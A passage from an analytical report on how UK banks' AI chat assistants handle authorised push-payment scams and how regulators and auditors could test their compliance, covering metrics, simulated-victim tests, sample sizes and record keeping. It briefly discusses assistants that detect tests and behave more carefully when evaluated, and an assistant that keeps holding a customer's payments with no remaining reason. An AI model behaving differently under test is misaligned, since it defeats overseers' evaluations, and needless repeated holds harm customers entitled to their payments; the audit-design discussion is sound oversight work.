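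*Darnley* supports this distinction. The Court of Appeal thought that Darnley should accept responsibility for walking out of the hospital. The UK Supreme Court disagreed because misleading information from the hospital had contributed to his decision to leave. In a scam, the misleading information comes from the fraudster rather than the bank, so the case does not make the bank responsible for the customer's decision. But it does show that pointing to her choice is a poor answer when somebody has misled her about the facts.

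The bank cannot be sure which customers have been deceived, because a customer paying a fraudster will insist that the payment is genuine, just as a customer paying an honest roofer would. The bank therefore needs facts that it can check.

A bank wrongs a customer if it keeps holding her payments after it has told her what it suspects, given her a fair chance to answer away from any caller, and found nothing new to justify another delay. Suppose she sends a written quote for roof work, staff confirm it with the roofer, and the bank releases a £6,000 deposit. If the assistant holds the second £6,000 a week later and asks the same questions, the bank is delaying her with no remaining reason to suspect fraud. A teller might be embarrassed to question her again, but an assistant will do it indefinitely unless the bank sets a limit. The bank should require a new fact for each further hold, such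 as a change in the roofer's bank details.

The hardest case is a customer who has heard the truth and partly believes it. She knows that her online partner's photographs belong to someone else, but she tells staff that she would rather risk the money than lose him. The bank should probably let her send £300 that she can afford to lose. It has better grounds to refuse a £30,000 payment from her pension, because she may still be under his influence and the loss could leave her unable to support herself. The bank's own money is also at stake, because the refund rules have no exception for a customer who promises to bear the loss.

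If the bank refuses the payment, a member of staff should tell her. If the assistant were left to keep asking how she met him until she gave up, she would get neither the payment nor a decision she could contest.

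## How compliance could be audited

An auditor has to look at a bank's conversations with customers to find out whether it treats scam victims properly. UK regulators and Pay.UK, which operates Faster Payments, already collect a good deal of data on APP scams, but nearly all of it concerns claims made after a payment.

### What Pay.UK and the PSR check

Every sending bank reports its closed claims to Pay.UK each month, even if it has none. Pay.UK's monitoring regime for the *FPS Reimbursement Rules*, which it revised in June 2026, has three measures:

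- the share of in-scope claims that the bank did not reimburse, by number and by value;
- the share that it did not close within 35 business days;
- the share that it rejected because the customer had not been cautious enough.

Pay.UK compares each bank's results with its past results and with those of other banks. A bank with unusually poor figures has to explain them and, if they don't improve, produce an action plan. Pay.UK can then write to the chief executive and refer the bank to the PSR, which enforces the rules. Pay.UK expects to take these last steps only rarely.

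Suppose the assistant raises the customer's limit without asking her anything, and she pays the fraudster £12,000. If the bank refunds her £11,900 within five days, it does well on all three measures. If the assistant had talked her out of paying, there would have been no claim to report.

The PSR's *Faster Payments APP scams* (2024) lists every figure that banks may have to supply. Only one item, a code for claims rejected because the customer disregarded an intervention, concerns what the bank told her before she paid. Banks do not report that code yet because the PSR has not brought into force the fuller standard that includes it. Even if banks did report it, the code would show that the bank relied on a warning but not how it worded the warning.

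Pay.UK could not check the wording, because it refuses to accept data on individual claims. Each bank vouches for its own figures by submitting them.

The PSR separately publishes results for 14 large banking groups on three metrics (PSR, 2023): the proportion of victims left out of pocket, the rate at which each group sends scam payments, and the rate at which it receives them. A better assistant should reduce the sending rate, but so would a better fraud model or fraudsters targeting another bank instead.

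### What the FCA checks

The Consumer Duty requires banks to monitor the outcomes their customers get, but lets them choose most of the measures. The FCA also compares firms with one another. Frontier Economics mentions FCA reviews of how firms detect mule accounts, and of several firms' anti-fraud controls and complaint handling, with a focus on APP fraud. A review like this could include reading chats, but no known review has scored what assistants told customers before a payment.

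The FCA's AI Live Testing comes closer. The FCA and its technical partner, Advai, help firms develop, assess and deploy AI systems, and the work covers evaluation methods and live monitoring. According to the FCA, the first group of seven firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA’s live AI testing push in UK* (2026) reports that a second group began testing in April 2026 and will continue until the end of the year. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

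That evaluation may contain methods that other banks could copy. But AI Live Testing is a voluntary support scheme, so a bank with a poor assistant need not apply, and the FCA (2025) planned for only about five to ten firms in each group.

Latham & Watkins expects the FCA to scrutinise firms' use of AI more closely, according to its briefing in LawFuel. For a bank's assistant, the most useful evidence of compliance would be a few measures that the bank always calculates the same way.

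### What to measure

In the table, a "scam chat" is a conversation about money, a payee or a limit that a customer had with the assistant in the 30 days before making or attempting an APP scam payment. Romance and investment scams may need a longer period.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scams challenged | Scam chats in which the assistant asked a probing question or gave a specific warning before the limit rose or the money left, divided by all scam chats | A warning about dishonest builders would count, even if the scam had nothing to do with builders |
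| Share handed over | Scam chats that reached trained staff before the money left, divided by all scam chats | An assistant that hands over every customer scores 100 per cent |
| Time to handover | Minutes from the first warning sign in the chat to the first reply from a member of staff | An average conceals the customers who waited all night or gave up |
| Money stopped | Value of the scam payments that customers attempted and had still not made 30 days later | Some customers will have paid from another bank |
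| False alarms | Legitimate payments in which the bank intervened, per 1,000 legitimate payments | A quick question counts the same as a four-day hold |
| Gaps between groups | The difference in each measure between, for example, customers over and under 70 | Small groups can show large gaps by chance |

For the first measure, an auditor could count a warning as a challenge only if it is as specific as the PSR's *APP Scams* (2024) requires.

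Banks should report false alarms separately for questions, holds and refusals, because the assistant's questions may clear most of the honest customers the detector flags. They also need to publish all six measures together, since a bank could easily improve any one by letting the others get worse.

### Simulated victims

The cheapest way to test an assistant is to have software play the customer:

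1. The auditor writes scenarios based on the bank's own fraud cases. Each one specifies what the customer believes, what her cover story is and what she will admit if the assistant asks.
2. The bank sets up dummy customers in a copy of its systems, complete with payment histories, fraud scores and working limit controls.
3. A language model plays each customer in a chat with the assistant.
4. The auditor mixes in honest customers, such as the one with the leaking roof, who open with the same words.
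5. The auditor scores what the assistant wrote and also checks the system's logs to find out whether the limit rose and whether staff got an alert.

In a scripted test, the customer sends the same messages every time. This is useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, but the script is of little use once the assistant asks a question its author did not foresee. In an adaptive test, another model plays the fraudster, reads the assistant's replies and coaches the customer. It might discover, for instance, that the assistant gives way whenever the customer says the builder is about to leave. Adaptive tests find more weaknesses, but they vary from run to run.

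In both kinds of test, the simulated victim has no savings to lose and isn't frightened. She may admit her cover story is false at the first sympathetic question, or never. Simulation can show whether the assistant asked questions, waited and handed the case over, but it is weak evidence that a real customer would have changed her mind. The auditor can at least compare how often simulated and real customers abandon a cover story.

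### Looking back from claims

Real scam chats are better evidence, but they are hard to find. If one chat in 10,000 involves a scam, a random sample of 1,000 chats has a 90 per cent chance of containing none (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). The auditor would need to read about 30,000 chats for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one scam.

Auditors can work much faster by starting from the scams that customers have reported. They take every report from a given period and search for the customer's chats, calls and branch visits before the payment. Graders then read each conversation and record what the bank asked, what it told the customer and what it did.

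Auditors who looked only at reimbursed claims would underestimate how often the assistant challenges scam payments, because a scam it stopped never becomes a claim. Suppose 100 customers who are being scammed talk to the assistant. It challenges 90 of them, and 60 of those decide not to pay. The other 30 pay, as do the ten it did not challenge. If all 40 are reimbursed, auditors would find that the assistant had challenged 30 of them, or 75 per cent, although it had challenged 90 per cent of the original 100.

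The auditor can reduce this bias by adding payments that the bank stopped and the customer later agreed were scams. The sample should also include claims the bank rejected and scams outside the refund rules. Without these, the sample would leave out customers who ignored a strong warning and many who lost money through cryptocurrency exchanges.

Hindsight is another problem, because a grader who knows that a customer lost £12,000 will notice warning signs everywhere. The auditor should mix the chats that preceded fraud with chats that preceded similar but legitimate payments, and not tell the graders which are which.

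Reviewing past claims also finds failures late. According to Frontier Economics, about 15 per cent of APP scams take more than six months to come to light, so some of last month's claims will reflect how the assistant behaved more than six months earlier.

### Mystery shopping

If an assistant doing a teller's work should perform at least as well as a competent teller, auditors need to compare the two. They can do this through mystery shopping, in which trained testers take the same scenarios to branches, the telephone line and the assistant.

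The auditor gives each tester an account with several months of ordinary spending and has them pay an account that the auditor controls, so it gets the money back. It assigns testers to channels at random so that the best actors don't all go to branches. Some testers play honest customers. Graders then score a written account of each conversation, with references to the channel removed as far as possible.

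A convincing tester may prompt an unnecessary 999 call, since staff are supposed to dial 999 when they suspect a scam. The tester has to reveal the test before anyone calls, so the auditor never sees whether staff would have done so. A few senior staff also need to know about the tests in advance. Visits cost far more than simulated chats, which keeps samples small. Testers will also forget some of what a teller asked, which could make tellers look worse than the assistant, because the transcript records everything the assistant said.

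### Reviewing false alarms

The other three methods mainly detect scams the bank missed. To find out how many customers the bank troubled over genuine payments, the auditor draws a random sample of payment requests in which the bank intervened, including those that customers abandoned. A few weeks later, the auditor asks each customer whether the payment was genuine, how long the bank delayed it and what harm the delay caused.

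Some customers will give the auditor wrong answers. A customer who still believes in a fake investment will call the payment genuine, so the auditor will record a false alarm even though the bank was right. Checking the same customers for scam reports 13 months later would correct many, but not all, of these errors.

Even an imperfect review would supply the kind of figures that firms did not give Frontier Economics. In a survey by the FCA and the PSR, one firm said it had held more payments after the refund rules began but now stopped fewer genuine ones. This method could test that claim. Some banks already try different warnings for different types of scam and sizes of payment, so they may have much of the data.

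### How many tests are enough

If the assistant gets through 300 simulated scams without a failure, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent.

If no test fails, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Bringing that limit down to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

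This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the scams customers face. Running 30 scenarios ten times each also produces 300 results, but if the assistant handles a given scenario the same way every time, the auditor has only 30 independent results, and the limit is closer to 10 per cent.

Estimating a rate takes a different formula. For 95 per cent confidence, the number of tests is

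1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

If the assistant challenges about 90 per cent of scams, an auditor needs about 384 tests (1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03²) to estimate that rate to within three percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were nearer 50 per cent, the auditor would need about 1,067.

A simulation can produce 384 scam chats in a day, but looking back through real customers' chats takes longer. *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator* reports that customers made 126,000 claims between October 2024 and June 2025, or 14,000 a month. A bank with a tenth of those claims would get 1,400 a month. If one victim in 20 had used the assistant beforehand, the bank would find 70 scam chats a month and need five and a half months to reach 384. The one-in-20 share is only an illustration, because nobody outside the banks knows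 the real figure.

Comparing groups requires larger samples. The auditor needs about 200 tests in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between challenge rates of 90 and 80 per cent, and about 680 in each to detect a difference between 90 and 85 per cent. If only 40 of the 384 chats involve customers with limited English, the margin of error for that group is about nine percentage points either way, so the bank could miss a serious gap.

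### Records to keep

None of these methods works unless the bank can reconstruct what happened. For each chat about a payment, a payee or a limit, it should keep:

- the full text, with times;
- the version of the model, and the instructions and fraud rules then in force;
- the data the assistant could see, and the bank's fraud score at the time, whether or not the assistant could see it;
- every action the system took, such as raising a limit, and the control that allowed it;
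- the time of any handover, how long the customer waited and the notes staff made;
- what became of the payment, and whether anyone later reported it as a scam.

Banks must already keep their decisions on individual claims, with reasons, for at least five years. The PSR also requires them to keep communications with customers about a claim, through any channel, and any internal audit reports on the related controls. It is doubtful whether this covers a chat that took place before there was a claim.

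A bank that deleted its chats after 13 months, to match the deadline for claims, would lose some of the most useful ones, because the deadline runs from the customer's last payment. If a romance scam victim asks the assistant about withdrawing her savings in March 2026 and makes her last payment in September, she has until October 2027 to claim, 19 months after the chat.

It would be sensible for the bank to keep chats about payments for at least two years, and any linked to a scam report, a hold or a complaint for at least six, since a customer generally has six years to go to the Ombudsman or sue for breach of contract. Data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary, so the bank should delete or anonymise the rest.

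Auditors rarely need a customer's name or account number, so the bank can replace these with codes. It has to do this carefully, because software that strips out every name might also remove the mismatch between "J. Carter" and the real account holder. Only a few people should see details of a customer's health. Money laundering reports should stay out of the audit file, to avoid tipping anyone off.

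### Testing again after a change

A good result applies only to the version the auditor tested. The bank should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the assistant's powers or the fraud score that triggers a question. It should also repeat them if it cuts the number of staff who take handovers, even though the software stays the same.

Some changes to the assistant come from the bank's AI supplier. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports the regulator's concern about firms depending too heavily on their suppliers. A bank's contract should entitle it to notice of a new model and let it keep the old one until the new one passes the audit.

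An unchanged overall score can hide new failures. Suppose the old and new versions each handle 285 of the same 300 scenarios correctly. The new version might have fixed 12 old failures and introduced 12 new ones. If all the new failures involve a customer who is on the phone with a caller, the bank shouldn't release the new version. The auditor should also keep some scenarios secret, because developers who know the scenarios will tune the assistant to them, perhaps unintentionally.

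### When AI does the grading

Reading thousands of chats is slow, so an auditor will probably want a language model to grade them. Regulators are unlikely to object in principle. The FCA has itself begun using AI tools to review firms' documents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Becomes Part of the Machinery of UK Financial Supervision* (2026).

But grading errors can make the assistant look better than it is. Suppose the assistant issued a challenge in 800 of 1,000 scam chats. If the AI grader recognises 98 per cent of those challenges but also passes 25 per cent of the 200 chats without one, it will count 784 + 50 = 834 challenges. The reported rate is only about three points too high, but the grader has missed 50 of the 200 failures, which are the chats the bank most needs to see.

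To correct the rate, trained people grade a random sample of the same chats without seeing the AI's marks, which shows how often the AI wrongly passes or wrongly fails a chat. The auditor then subtracts the false pass rate from the reported rate and divides by the difference between the AI's pass rates for compliant and noncompliant chats: (0.834 − 0.25) ÷ (0.98 − 0.25) = 0.80. People should also read every chat that ended in a large loss. The grader should preferably be a different model from the assistant, since the same model may accept the same bad answers it gives.

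### Assistants that behave differently in tests

Language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may be more careful as a result. A dummy customer with no spending history, or a payee called "Test Builder", would make the test easy to recognize. Test results could also differ from live performance because the test system has a perfect feed of fraud scores while the live feed often fails, or because staff answer test handovers at noon but real ones at midnight.

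The auditor can make the tests harder for the assistant to recognise by running some through the ordinary app, on accounts with realistic histories. It should also compare test results with real chats about the same type of scam. A gap may come from how the real chats were selected rather than from different behaviour, since looking back from claims alone made a 90 per cent challenge rate look like 75 per cent. If the gap remains after the auditor adds the scams that the bank stopped, the bank should trust the figure from real chats.

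### Who should audit

The team that built the assistant should test it constantly but not certify it. Banks already have separate risk and compliance staff, and internal auditors who report to the board. They know the systems and can see customers' data, so they could run the regular tests. But they also work for the bank, and an awkward finding may delay a product their colleagues have spent two years on.

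An outside auditor would be more independent, provided it did not also sell the bank its assistant or fraud software. It should choose its own scenarios, draw its own samples from the bank's records and send the same report to the board and the FCA. The bank would still pay the auditor, as companies pay the auditors of their accounts. If the FCA has serious doubts, it can use section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to require a report from an independent expert, again at the bank's expense.

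Pay.UK is less suited to the job. The Payment Systems Regulator explains that some of the major banks Pay.UK monitors also own it, and it would have to start accepting the individual records it now rejects. A consumer group could use its members' accounts to do some mystery shopping without a bank's permission, but it could not see fraud scores or real victims' chats.

The FCA is best placed to set common definitions and publish the results, much as the PSR does for the 14 banking groups. The PSR could make a modest start sooner by having banks add one more figure to the data they report on each month's claims, the number of cases in which the customer had contacted the bank, through any channel, in the 30 days before paying. It would have to give banks at least 90 days' notice under its own rules.
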